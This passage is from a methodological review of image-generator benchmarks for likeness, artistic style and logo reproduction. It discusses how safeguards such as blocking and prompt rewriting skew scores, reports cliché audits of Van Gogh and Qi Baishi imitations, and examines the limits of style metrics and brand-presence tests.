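| Blocks the request or the finished picture | An error message and no picture | The product draws the same scene when the prompt names nobody |
| Rewrites the prompt | A good picture of a generic subject | The product shows the rewritten prompt |
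| Removes names from the training data | A generic subject, even from downloaded weights | Famous names do no better than invented ones |
| Erases a subject from a finished model | A wrong or generic subject for that name | An earlier copy of the model draws the subject well |

Blocking is the easiest to detect, while a rewritten prompt is much harder because the picture can follow every other instruction. When a test prompt asked for LeBron James as a jockey in the Kentucky Derby, OpenAI's system replaced his name with "a professional basketball player". The picture could have the horse, the racecourse and the requested painting style, and a face network would still score it near zero.

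A model can also make such a change itself. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 says the thinking mode was trained to turn a request that breaks the rules into a safe picture. On prompts designed to produce forbidden images, 22.0% of the standard mode's pictures broke the rules before filtering, compared with 6.7% in thinking mode. A tester would see fewer blocked pictures and more altered ones.

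Removing names from the training data affects everyone who uses the model, including people who run it themselves. OpenAI filtered the training data for ChatGPT Images 2.5 to reduce personal information, but it has not said whether this affected the names of public figures.

In concept erasure, developers change a finished model so that it no longer produces a chosen subject. Verma and colleagues mention methods for removing artists' styles, copyrighted material and explicit content. Removing one subject without damaging others is difficult. *ForceForget* (2026) describes an erasure method and a test for such damage. The test uses 25 pictures of each of 110 celebrities whom Stable Diffusion 1.4 originally drew well. A program that recognises celebrities then checks whether the right person is still among its five best guesses.

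This test can reveal damage to famous faces, but it starts with people the model already drew recognisably. It could miss damage to less famous faces, where a small change in the weights might erase a weak likeness.

### Why a refusal should not count as zero

Suppose a tester asks for pictures of 100 people, and the product blocks 40 requests and draws 54 of the other 60 people correctly. Counting the blocked requests as failures gives a score of 54%, while leaving them out gives 90%. Without blocking, the model's score on all 100 people could be anywhere from 54%, if it failed on every blocked name, to 94%, if it succeeded on all of them. The true figure is probably nearer the top of that range, because providers are more likely to block requests for famous people, whom models usually draw better.

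Safeguards can make a likeness benchmark greatly underestimate a model's ability to depict public figures. OpenAI tested an early version of DALL-E 3, with its safeguards on, using 500 prompts that requested public figures. Only 2.5% of the pictures contained a public figure, and none did after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. Yet OpenAI says that the early version could "reliably generate images of public figures".

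Leaving out the visible refusals would not have corrected this. In another test, OpenAI used 500 early-user prompts that were likely to produce public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8%, and the image system blocked a further 29.0%. Only 0.7% produced a public figure, and the remaining 36.5% produced an ordinary picture without one. Some of those remaining prompts may not have named anybody, but where they did, a tester would see a normal picture of the wrong person and could easily call it a coverage gap.

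OpenAI now reports separate outcomes in its safety tests. For the larger of the two ChatGPT Images 2.5 models, 77.0% of prompts designed to break the rules led to a safe picture, safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.1% led to a forbidden picture that a user would have seen. A likeness test would have to divide the safe pictures further, because harmless portraits of the requested politician and of a stranger both count as safe.

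Testers can report the share of blocked requests alongside the likeness score for the pictures they received, and mark any prompts they know the product rewrote. OpenAI's current policies permit benchmarking but prohibit attempts to bypass its safeguards, so testers have to keep blocked names in the results and mark them as unknown.

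## Why does "in the style of" a painter produce the painter's clichés?

Image generators associate the most famous painters with a few features of their best-known works, and often add those features to scenes where they don't belong. For example, a request for a quiet subway platform in the style of Van Gogh may produce the swirling sky of *The Starry Night*. With less famous painters, the more common problem is probably that the picture hardly resembles their work.

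### Copying, imitation and painterly texture

When a prompt names a painter, the model may copy a particular painting. It may instead imitate the painter's manner, such as the composition, colours and brushwork, in a scene the painter never painted. Or it may just add generic brush marks, which can pass for an imitation if the viewer doesn't know the painter well. Most users want the painter's manner, so a test of style coverage needs to measure how well the model imitates it.

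Moayeri, Basu and colleagues (2024) tested how often a model copies whole paintings by prompting Stable Diffusion 2 with the titles of 1,500 works by Van Gogh (*Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*). They compared each result with the real painting using embeddings from DINO, a general vision network. The vast majority of the similarities were below 0.75, which the team considers far from a duplicate. Yet features of Van Gogh's style appeared consistently, even in pictures that looked nothing like the painting named in the prompt.

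### The audit of canonical shortcuts

*Beyond Starry Night* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "canonical shortcut" for an artist's best-known motif or treatment when a model inserts it unprompted. A swirling sky is not a shortcut if the user wants a night scene from Van Gogh's time in Saint-Rémy, where he painted *The Starry Night*.

In an audit published in August 2026, researchers tested four open-weight models: FLUX.2 Klein, Qwen-Image, LongCat-Image and HunyuanImage 3.0. They wrote 1,000 neutral prompts for Van Gogh and 1,000 for Qi Baishi, a Chinese ink painter who died in 1957. The prompts did not mention a period or motif. Three volunteers reviewed each image, and a feature counted only if at least two of them marked it.

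| Painter | Unrequested feature | Approximate share of images |
|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | Swirling sky from *The Starry Night* | 55% |
| Van Gogh | Saturated blue and yellow, whatever the scene | 52% |
| Van Gogh | Thick paint throughout, whatever the period | 26% |
| Van Gogh | Cypresses | 17% |
| Qi Baishi | Generic ink background, such as mountains, pines or mist | 45% |
| Qi Baishi | Calligraphic inscription | 23% |
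| Qi Baishi | Decorative Chinese illustration instead of his ink wash | 12% |

A cypress on a subway platform is clearly a failure, but a user who names Van Gogh without naming a period may expect blue and yellow. Some of the errors in the Qi Baishi results, such as mountains, pines and mist, are clichés of Chinese ink painting in general. Qi Baishi is better known for shrimps, insects and flowers. The models seem to have reproduced features of the tradition where they had not learned enough about his own work.

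### Why a name brings its motifs along

Xing and colleagues attribute the clichés to shortcut learning, in which a network relies on an easy cue that usually works instead of learning the underlying structure. Suppose a training set has 5,000 pictures captioned with Van Gogh's name, and 2,000 of them are copies of *The Starry Night*. A swirling sky is then right for 40% of the captions, although very few of his roughly 860 oil paintings have one. The model can therefore reduce its training error much more by linking the name to the sky than by learning how he varied his colours and brushwork across subjects and periods.

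The team did not count the training images, so this explanation is plausible but untested. Training that rewards attractive pictures could also favour saturated colours and dramatic skies. Running the same prompts without the painter's name would show how much of the effect comes from the name.

An earlier experiment supports the idea that models learn a painter's manner and subjects together. In *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024) prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 for paintings by artists whose styles it could already imitate well, first with no set subject and then with a dog. They scored the results with CSD, a network they had built to compare styles. Specifying a dog tended to lower the score more for artists whose own paintings resembled one another (correlation 0.568). The score fell a lot for Antoine Blanchard, who mostly painted Paris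 streets, and much less for Picasso, whose work is more varied. If the model had learned each painter's manner separately from the usual subjects, the variety of the painter's work should have mattered less.

Xing and colleagues studied only two painters, Van Gogh and Qi Baishi, because each artist required specialised knowledge and trained reviewers. Their percentages therefore describe these two very famous painters, and perhaps others with one or two world-famous images, but they don't show what happens with obscure painters. If a painter falls below the imitation threshold, the model probably has no cliché to insert.

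A request for a lesser-known artist's style may instead produce another artist's clichés. In *Back to Back with a Copy*, Dinu, Mihail and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro image model works by 12 contemporary artists, most of them from the same gallery, and asked for new works in the same style. Even with an example of the right style, the model often drifted towards famous art such as Egon Schiele's figures or Grant Wood's *American Gothic*.

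### Atelier: planning around the clichés

Xing and colleagues built a system called Atelier to reduce these shortcuts without retraining the image generator. A language model turns the request into a plan that lists what must stay recognisable, what the painter's style may change, which period to follow and which clichés to avoid. The system then retrieves information about the painter, along with small patches of real paintings that suit particular parts of the scene, such as the foreground or the sky.

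One or more generators draw pictures from the plan, and two critics check the results. One critic, a vision-language model, evaluates the whole picture, and the other, AuthCritic, examines patches of brushwork. For Van Gogh, the team trained AuthCritic on 15,000 patches divided equally between his paintings, AI imitations and other painters' work. It correctly separated real Van Gogh patches from the rest in 91.65% of held-out cases. Atelier uses the critics' comments to revise the plan, and the generators draw again.

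To test Atelier, three people checked each picture for the features in the audit. The table shows the share of pictures with at least one unrequested cliché:

| System | Van Gogh (358 pictures) | Qi Baishi (80 pictures) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 76.8% | 71.3% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 69.6% | 68.8% |
| Atelier using these two models | 52.0% | 43.8% |
| FLUX.2 Klein | 57.0% | 53.8% |
| LongCat-Image | 54.2% | 48.8% |
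| Qwen-Image | 51.7% | 48.8% |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 48.0% | 40.0% |
| Atelier using these four models | 31.6% | 28.8% |

The models without Atelier received carefully written prompts that included an instruction not to replace the requested subject. With these prompts, the four open-weight models added a *Starry Night* sky to about 20% of their Van Gogh pictures on average, compared with 55% in the original audit. Better prompts may explain much of the drop, but the scenes also differed, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

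The commercial models produced more clichés than the open-weight ones. GPT-Image-2 added unrequested cypresses to 33.8% of its Van Gogh pictures, compared with at most 9.3% for any of the four open-weight models. Yet GPT-Image-2 was better at Van Gogh's style overall. For scenes based on 100 of his paintings, its average style distance from his real work was 66.55, compared with 74.82 for the best open-weight model (lower is closer). A model can evidently learn a painter's style better and still overuse his motifs.

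Xing and colleagues suggest that the commercial models have stronger associations with famous artists. These models also lack a separate field for things to leave out, so Atelier had to put its warnings in the main prompt. The two versions of Atelier used different language models for planning, which could account for some of the difference. But the commercial models also produced more clichés on their own, so the generators are probably the main cause.

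Atelier clearly reduced the clichés, but the test favored it because its instructions warned it about the same features that the reviewers then counted. The result shows that the system can suppress known clichés, but it might not catch one that nobody had listed.

The improvement in style was smaller. On the scenes from real paintings, Atelier's style distance with the commercial models was 64.22, only slightly better than GPT-Image-2 alone. In a blind comparison of five systems, 15 art-trained raters ranked Atelier first most often, about 41% or 42% of the time, with GPT-Image-2 second. A third round of revision barely changed the style distance, from 79.61 to 79.50.

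Extending Atelier to thousands of painters would take a lot of work, because each painter needs a library of annotated patches and a list of clichés. For Qi Baishi, whose library was smaller than Van Gogh's, the system had to use a generic patch for 52.5% of the planned changes.

### Scoring style with CSD

Reviewers can count motifs such as cypresses, but comparing styles across hundreds of artists requires an automatic score. The most widely used is CSD (Contrastive Style Descriptors). Somepalli and colleagues started with CLIP and trained it further on 511,921 web images with 3,840 tags for artists, media and movements. The training moved the embeddings of images with a shared tag closer together and pushed the others apart. It also made the embeddings insensitive to flips, rotations and changes of size. The team left out blurring and colour changes, which are common in this kind of training,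 because they alter style.

The team scored each generated picture by its similarity to the average embedding of the artist's real paintings. After looking at results for 96 artists, they suggested that a score below 0.5 means the style is absent and one above 0.8 strongly indicates that it is present.

On WikiArt, CSD's closest match to a painting was by the same artist 64.56% of the time, compared with 59.4% for CLIP. Random guessing among the 1,119 artists would be right about 0.09% of the time. Most wrong matches were to artists in the same movement. For example, CSD confused Monet with Alfred Sisley and Gustave Loiseau, who also painted Impressionist landscapes.

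CSD can reveal a likely coverage gap. Stable Diffusion 1.4 captured the style of Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy illustrator, but version 2.1 did not. Somepalli and colleagues later found a news report that version 2.1's training data had excluded his work. The two versions also use different text encoders, so the missing pictures may not be the only cause.

CSD was trained only on LAION images with aesthetic scores of at least 6, so it may be less reliable for painters whose work the aesthetic predictor scores poorly, such as Picasso and Dalí.

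Frochte (2026), in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, tested whether CSD scores can be read as an absolute measure of style, using 1,799 public-domain works by 91 artists. For each artist, Frochte calculated a gap:

gap = median similarity among the artist's own works − highest median similarity to another artist's works

A negative gap means the artist's works typically look more like someone else's than like one another. Delacroix's works had a median similarity of 0.372 to each other and 0.455 to Goya's, a gap of −0.083. The gap was negative for 23 of the 91 artists, but only two of those gaps were clearly below zero when Frochte allowed for the small number of works.

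Part of the problem is that Goya's works form a very tight group in the embedding, close to many other artists. A correction called CSLS lowers the scores of pictures and artists that are close to everything around them. When scores were averaged over each artist's works, CSLS reduced the number of negative gaps from 15 to 4. Without such a correction, a one- or two-point difference in CSD between generators is weak evidence that one imitates a painter better.

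### ArtSavant: can software name the painter?

Moayeri and colleagues designed ArtSavant to identify an artist from a whole set of pictures. Its reference collection has about 91,000 paintings by 372 artists, each with at least 100 works on WikiArt.

ArtSavant has two methods. DeepMatch is a small neural network that predicts each picture's artist from CLIP embeddings. It attributes the whole set to an artist only if it matches at least half of the pictures to that artist. TagMatch labels each picture with readable terms from a list of 260, covering features such as colour, shape and medium, then finds combinations of terms that few artists share. In the collection, only Loiseau had the combination "landscape", "simple colors" and "impressionistic". TagMatch is less accurate, but an artist or a judge can see the reason for its attribution.

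The team tested both methods on real paintings they had held back and on images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and OpenJourney. The prompts combined a real painting's title with the artist's name.

| Method | Artists matched from real paintings | Artists matched from generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMatch | 89.3% | 20.2% |
| TagMatch, first choice | 61.6% | 12.95% |
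| TagMatch, among the first five | 82.5% | 37.3% |

The majority rule may make DeepMatch's result look worse than it is, because an artist recognised in 45% of the pictures counts as a failure. But the gap between real and generated pictures is also large when pictures are counted individually. DeepMatch identified the artist of 72.8% of real paintings, while the average for generated pictures was 25.9%. Some of the drop may come from general differences between real and generated images, since DeepMatch was trained only on real ones.

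DeepMatch did much better on sixteen artists, recognising on average at least 75% of the pictures generated in their styles. These artists included Van Gogh, Monet and Renoir, but also Cindy Sherman and Jacek Yerka, two living artists whose styles some products would now block users from imitating. Fame therefore helps but doesn't fully determine which styles a model can reproduce.

These results date from 2024, and not all newer models do better. Frochte prompted FLUX.1-dev with 22 neutral subjects, each followed by "art by" and an artist's name, made three pictures per prompt, and used CSD to rank the 91 artists by stylistic similarity to each picture. The right artist came first for 56% of the pictures for the Japanese printmaker Sharaku and 53% for Georges de La Tour. Frederic Church, an American landscape painter, came first for only 26% of his pictures but was among the first five for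 88%, so the model had apparently learned his tradition better than his individual style. For Van Gogh, Monet and Klimt, the right artist came first for at most one of the 66 pictures made for each.

These results contrast sharply with ArtSavant's for Van Gogh and Monet, but the tests were different. ArtSavant's prompts used the titles of real paintings, which suggest the painter's usual subjects. CSD is also a strict test, because even when Frochte trained FLUX.1-dev further on real Monets, CSD ranked Monet first for only 15% of the new pictures. The low scores suggest that the name alone has a weak effect in FLUX.1-dev, but they exaggerate how poor the imitations are. I would not extend these results to the 2026 models, because GPT-Image-2 came much closer to Van Gogh's real work than the open-weight models that Xing and colleagues tested.

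### The 2025 comparison of twelve generators

Asking people whether a picture looks human-made avoids some of the problems with embeddings. *A Critical Assessment of Modern Generative Models' Ability to Replicate Artistic Styles* (Asperti, George and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 generators on 73 prompts covering five centuries of European painting. Most prompts described a period and style in detail, and some also named a painter. The researchers kept 953 of the best pictures.

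About 600 people each saw 20 pictures, a mixture of generated ones and real paintings from the National Gallery of Art in Washington, and judged whether a human or an AI had made them. A smaller group, including members of a fine arts department, rated how well the pictures matched their prompts. The researchers turned these ratings into a score from −1 to 1 and published the six best models on each test:

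| Model | Generated pictures mistaken for human work | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ideogram 2.0 | 49% | 0.29 |
| Midjourney 6.1 | 43% | 0.32 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 36% | 0.22 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 33% | Outside the top six |
| OmniGen | 32% | Outside the top six |
| DALL-E 3 | 30% | 0.36 |
| Leonardo Phoenix | Outside the top six | 0.37 |
| Flux 1.1 Pro | Outside the top six | 0.08 |

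Overall, people took about 29% of the generated pictures for human work, compared with about 80% of the real paintings. The first figure would probably have been lower if the best pictures had not been selected. It is also weak evidence of whether the style was right, since a convincing Cubist painting would do well even if the prompt had asked for a Renaissance one. That may be how Stable Diffusion 1.5 came fourth even though it often failed to follow parts of the prompt.

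People mistook 40% of the models' Cubist pictures and 38% of their Impressionist ones for human work, but only 24% of the Renaissance, 21% of the Baroque and 16% of the naïve ones. Naïve painting often has flat space and odd proportions, but the models tended to add realistic depth.

Asperti and colleagues identify excessive realism as the main obstacle. Portraits in seventeenth-century styles had photographic skin pores and sharp reflections. Some pictures also contained anachronisms, such as a van in a winter landscape after Pieter Bruegel the Elder. Midjourney's *Baptism of Christ* gave Jesus the wound from his later crucifixion. This resembles a canonical shortcut, because the model added a familiar feature of its subject that didn't fit the scene.

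None of the 12 models is among the leading products of 2026, so the study's ranking is out of date, but its description of the errors is still useful.

### Does a style score measure style?

"Style" has no agreed definition, so a style score may measure the subject or the colours instead, and so favour clichés. For example, if a Van Gogh score rises when a picture contains a wheat field, a model can improve its score by adding wheat fields to every picture.

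There is good evidence that measures of style also pick up subject matter. *CleanStyle* (2026) reports that two common style scores, based on CLIP and DINO, could stay high when unwanted wheat fields or puppets from an example picture appeared in the generated image. ArtSavant's tags also mix subject with style, since "landscape" helped to identify Loiseau and "boats" the Dutch painter Salomon van Ruysdael.

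CSD reduces the influence of subject matter but probably does not remove it. When Somepalli and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 for a painting in an artist's style, CSD's closest match was by that artist 24.5% of the time. This fell to 10.8% when the prompt required a woman and 4.9% when it required a dog. The experiment can't show whether the model imitates painters less well when it has to draw a dog, or whether CSD relied partly on the painters' usual subjects to match their work.

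The artist labels used to train and test these networks are also a problem. *MegaStyle* (2026) points out that one artist's works can differ greatly in style, so a network that places them far apart may be right. Somepalli and colleagues say that their definition, which ties style to the artist, is not definitive. A score can also fail on kinds of art it wasn't built for. In *World Editing* (2026), a test of textures for video games, CSD agreed with human judgements of style only slightly more often than chance, scoring 0.54 where guessing gives 0.50, while another measure scored 0.66.

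Researchers can limit these problems by choosing better comparisons. *Borrow the Style, Follow the Prompt* (2026) compares each result with examples of the style that do not contain the original subject. For prompts that specify a period, Xing and colleagues compare the pictures only with paintings from that period, so a *Starry Night* sky worsens the score when the user asked for Van Gogh's Paris years.

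*The Art That Poses Back* (Dinu, Mihail and colleagues, 2026) argues for several scores instead of one. The researchers asked ChatGPT for 72 imitations of works by the same 12 contemporary artists and used five networks to compare them with the originals. The imitations were close to the originals in texture and colour but much further from them in composition and fine detail. The paper describes the difference in composition as a failure to reproduce it, but the prompt had asked for a "different composition and concept", so some of the distance comes from the model following instructions.

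The artists also rated how well they recognised their own style, on a scale from 1 to 10. ChatGPT averaged 3.58. The team noted that this rating corresponded closely to the distance measured by one network, VGG19, and took this as a sign that the network captured what the artists noticed. The later test of Gemini undermines that idea. Gemini's average rating was higher than ChatGPT's, at 4.99, but its VGG19 distance was also slightly higher, at 0.699 compared with 0.674, when a better imitation should have lowered it. Its CLIP distance was lower, at 0.167 compared with 0.197.

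These disagreements make small differences in style scores hard to trust, but reviewers can still audit clichés, because they can see whether a picture has an unrequested cypress without agreeing on what style is. Judging the rest of the imitation takes people who know the work. Dinu and colleagues tested a picture by Ciprian Mureșan that mocked communist propaganda by showing young Pioneers as rebels and villains. ChatGPT and Gemini both replaced them with ordinary patriotic drummers. A network that measures colour and texture could not detect that the satire was missing.

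## Why are logos hard, and what do brand tests show?

A logo has one official design, so a picture that changes its proportions, colours or lettering is wrong even if everyone recognises the brand. Brand tests show that open-weight models from 2024 can draw several world-famous brands recognisably. These tests don't show whether the logos are exact, and no published test seems to measure that for logos requested by name alone.

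### One correct design

Image generators produce plausible variations, which works better for portraits than for logos. For example, Audi's logo has four rings, so a version with five is wrong.

Training does little to correct small mistakes in a logo, because a misplaced ring on a small car badge barely changes the squared error. The autoencoder may blur the badge anyway. Companies also redesign their logos, so pictures captioned with the same brand name can show different shapes.

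Lettering is another constraint, though newer models spell much better than older ones. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) reports scores on LongText-Bench, which tests long passages of text in pictures, of 0.956 in English for OpenAI's GPT-Image 1 and 0.607 for FLUX.1-dev. In Chinese, the scores were 0.619 and 0.005. But a logo needs the right letter shapes as well as the right spelling, so "Coca-Cola" in a plain typeface isn't the company's logo.

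Famous logos should be easier to memorise than a face that ages, because they appear in nearly the same form in a huge number of pictures. A small company's logo lacks this advantage. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash often drew the usual four rings when asked for an Audi with five, and that Stable Diffusion 3.0 similarly often kept the Earth's usual colours.

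### Inventing a logo and reproducing one

Many logo tests ask the model to invent a logo, which is a different skill from reproducing a real one. Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) wrote 100 prompts of the form "a logo of X that does Y" for HEIM, the benchmark introduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*. One prompt describes a technology company that makes smartphones and personal computers. The benchmark uses these prompts to assess aesthetics and originality, and doesn't compare the images with real logos. If a model produced a perfect copy of Apple's logo for that prompt, raters should mark it down for originality.

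More recent tests of logo invention check for particular features. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) includes a checklist for whether a logo has clearly visible text reading "MaurzTV", a round shape, and elements related to space and science. For *LogoDiffuser* (2026), 100 people rated generated logos for text accuracy, design quality and fit with the requested concept.

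These tests are useful to somebody starting a business. They are a weak measure of coverage gaps, because the prompt describes everything that must be in the picture and many different designs can pass.

### UNBRANDING: twelve famous brands

In *From Unlearning to UNBRANDING*, Malarz, Manjak and colleagues (2025) tested how often models produce existing brands. They want to remove branding from generated pictures, so they regard a high score as a problem. The unmodified models' scores are also the best available evidence on brand coverage.

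The benchmark, published in December 2025, has 1,759 prompts for 12 brands. For each brand, about 50 prompts include its name, as in "BMW car", and up to 100 more only hint at it, as in "German car". The team used GPT-5 to help write prompts that specify the product's features, the setting, the lighting and the style.

A judge model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, looks at each picture and chooses one of the 12 brands or "no brand". The brand presence score is the share of pictures for which it chooses the intended brand:

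| Brand | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nike | 0.65 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Puma | 0.36 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Adidas | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Emirates | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| McDonald's | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Coca-Cola | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Apple | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| BMW | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
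| Audi | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Mercedes | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Average of all 12 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

The other two brands are Singapore Airlines and Monster, the energy drink. The average rose with newer models, but more for some brands than others. From Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 3.5, the average for the three sportswear brands rose from 0.45 to 0.95, while the average for the three car brands rose only from 0.42 to 0.51.

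The indirect prompts probably explain much of the difference. "German car" fits BMW, Audi and Mercedes equally well, but a perfect BMW counts as a miss if the prompt was written for Mercedes. The score of 0.45 is therefore weak evidence that Stable Diffusion 3.5 cannot draw a Mercedes.

The indirect prompts also make the high scores harder to interpret. With 50 direct prompts and 100 indirect ones, a model that drew the brand whenever the prompt named it, and never otherwise, would score about 0.33. Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 1.00 for Nike, so it must have produced recognisable Nike products even when the prompt didn't name Nike, much like the unrequested cypresses in imitations of Van Gogh. Scores for the direct prompts alone would measure coverage better, but the published table combines the two kinds.

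The way the team selected prompts also raises the scores. They generated a picture for each candidate prompt, had another model caption it, and discarded the prompt if the caption didn't mention the brand. People then reviewed the remaining prompts. The paper doesn't name the model that generated these pictures. If it was one of the newer models, the selection may also have widened their lead over Stable Diffusion 1.4.

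The judge also makes mistakes. It matched human labels 90.8% of the time, but reported a brand in 21.3% of pictures without one. Malarz and colleagues describe a test set with equal numbers of branded and unbranded pictures. That false-alarm rate would limit accuracy on such a set to 89.4%, so the two figures must have somewhat different bases. Because of these false alarms, the judge may have counted some pictures of ordinary shoes as Nike.

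FLUX.1-dev beat SDXL here, although it did worse on Casey Wilson's face and slightly worse on FactIP's celebrities. A possible but untested explanation is that recaptioning preserves brand names better than people's names. A captioning model can often read the brand name on a shoe or a can, but a photograph of an actress rarely has her name written on it.

### Trade dress

People can often recognise a product without seeing its logo, from features such as the contour of a Coca-Cola bottle or the paired "kidney" grille of a BMW. These identifying features are called trade dress. Trade dress can vary more than a logo, since a grille can look different from car to car and still be recognisably BMW's.

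The UNBRANDING judge is instructed to use both logos and trade dress. To separate the two, Malarz and colleagues digitally removed the logos from 99 generated pictures of BMWs. The judge identified every car as a BMW both before and after the change. The task was fairly easy, because the only other car brands on its list were Audi and Mercedes. But the result shows that a picture can get full marks for brand presence without a logo, so a convincing BMW with a badly warped logo would probably pass too.

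The team also trained detectors on 4,800 generated pictures to find logos, brand lettering and trade dress separately. Their false alarm rate was 14.0%, lower than the judge's, but their overall accuracy was only 54.3%. Even a perfect detector of this kind would show only that a picture contains something people would label as the logo. If the annotators marked slightly distorted logos as logos, the detectors learned to accept them.

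Attempts to remove brands from generated pictures suggest that models learn a brand and its products together. One erasure method reduced brand presence in Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 43.7% to 1.1%, but the new pictures scored only 2.6% for similarity to the originals. Negating the brand in the prompt preserved FLUX.1-dev's pictures much better (83.1% similarity), but brand presence hardly fell, from 74.7% to 73.2%. The methods may be crude, but if a model stored the logo separately, removing it shouldn't have destroyed the rest of the picture so often.

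### Logos described without a name

Older models did much worse on logos than on other familiar subjects. ImplicitBench, the 2024 benchmark whose celebrity results appear above, also asked for landmarks, food, clothing, architecture, art, festivals and logos without naming them. For example, a prompt for McDonald's mentioned famous American fast food and an M. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, judge whether each picture showed the intended subject, and people checked the results:

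| Model | Logos | All seven categories |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 36% | 82% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 48% | 83% |
| SDXL | 41% | 84% |
| Midjourney | 56% | 85% |
| DALL-E 2 | 36% | 84% |
| DALL-E 3 | 61% | 89% |

No model scored below 79% in any other category. The prompts for landmarks and food also described the subject without naming it, so indirect prompts can't fully explain the logo scores. But logos may be harder to describe. "An iron tower in Paris" leaves little doubt about the subject, while a few words about a company and a shape could fit several brands.

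The test covered only about 30 logos, so most of the differences between models could be due to chance. The gap between logos and everything else is far too large to be explained that way. OpenAI's restrictions on branded objects may also have lowered the DALL-E scores.

### DOGS: how closely do pictures resemble the real logo?

UNBRANDING and ImplicitBench both rely on a judge's memory of a brand. A paper from October 2026 instead compares generated pictures with the real logos. Zou, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *DOGS*, built a system that writes prompts for new logos while avoiding existing trademarks. To test it, they collected the logos of 100 brands and used three kinds of prompt for each. One named the brand, another described the company without naming it, and the last described only the design. They then calculated what they call the leakage lift from CLIP embeddings:

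leakage lift = similarity to the brand's real logo − similarity to a random other brand's logo

The subtraction matters because most logos look somewhat alike to CLIP. A generic logo should have a lift of about zero.

| Prompt | SDXL-Lightning | FLUX.1-schnell | DOGS, with either model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the brand | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Describes the company | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Describes the design | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.03 |

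Both generators produced pictures much closer to the real logo when given the brand's name than when given a description of the design. They had evidently learned what at least some of the logos look like.

The published average lifts are hard to interpret because they don't show whether a model copied some logos exactly or imitated all of them vaguely. Suppose two unrelated logos typically have a similarity of 0.55. An exact copy has a similarity of 1 to the original, so its lift would be 0.45. FLUX.1-schnell's average lift of 0.20 could then mean that it copied 44 of the 100 logos exactly and drew generic designs for the rest, or that every picture was a vague imitation.

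DOGS keeps the lift low by removing brand names from the request and rewarding designs that differ from existing logos. This helps a company that wants an original logo, but a user who asks for a real brand's logo gets a different, professional-looking design. A tester who sees only the picture could mistake this for a coverage gap.

### Recognisable but wrong

Suppose an imaginary company, Norva, has a logo of three blue bars above its name. The bars are 12 units wide and 20, 40 and 60 units tall. A generator draws them with the right widths and positions, but makes the tallest bar only 50 units tall and the blue a little too light. The same picture passes some tests and fails others:

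| Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A judge chooses the brand from a list | Norva | Pass |
| Spelling of the name | 5 of 5 letters correct | Pass |
| Number of bars | 3 of 3 | Pass |
| Height of each bar, within 2% | Tallest bar 17% too short | Fail |
| Overlap with the official bars, at least 0.98 | 0.92 | Fail |
| Colour, within 5 points out of 255 | Each colour channel 20 points too high | Fail |

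The overlap is the area the two sets of bars share, divided by the total area they cover together. The official bars cover 12 × (20 + 40 + 60) = 1,440 square units. The generated bars cover 1,320, all inside the official shape, so the overlap is 1,320 / 1,440, or about 0.92. Norva's designers would still reject the file because of the short bar, even though a customer might never notice it.

This example uses a flat logo seen from the front. On a creased shirt, the bars of a correct logo would also appear to be the wrong height, so an evaluator would have to correct for folds and perspective first.

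CLIP similarity can miss such errors. *LoGAN* (2026) describes a system that redraws film-title logos in other languages, using the original lettering as a guide. The paper compares individual characters from LoGAN and Google's Nano Banana with the correct ones. LoGAN's PSNR was 18.67 and Nano Banana's was 15.75, which correspond to pixel errors of roughly 30 and 42 out of 255. Their CLIP similarities were almost the same, at 0.968 and 0.958, so Nano Banana's characters could score close to the maximum of 1 and still differ visibly from the correct ones.

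Judge models also overlook changes to familiar logos. Vo and colleagues altered the logos of three car brands and two shoe brands, for example by adding a fourth stripe to Adidas's three. They then asked five vision-language models to count the parts. The models made no mistakes on unaltered pictures of familiar subjects, including logos. On the altered logos, they were right 17.57% of the time for shoe logos and 0.44% for car logos, which were often smaller. They usually gave the number of parts in the real logo.

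Writing the subject's name in the altered pictures lowered accuracy by another 2 to 6 points across the team's tests. This is a concern for coverage tests because the judge usually knows which brand the picture is supposed to show.

Newer models have improved on this kind of task but still make many mistakes. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 554 pairs of pictures, each with a normal version and one altered to show the wrong number of parts. The subjects ranged from animals to the Starbucks logo. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal pictures but 49.5% on the altered ones, where people scored 97.5%. They were more likely to overlook a missing part than an extra one. Warning them that some pictures had been altered raised their accuracy only to 53.8%.

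These experiments asked the judges to count without showing them the correct logo. A judge that can compare the picture with an official copy may do better, but evaluators would need to test that before relying on it to judge exact shapes.

### Exact logos and smaller brands

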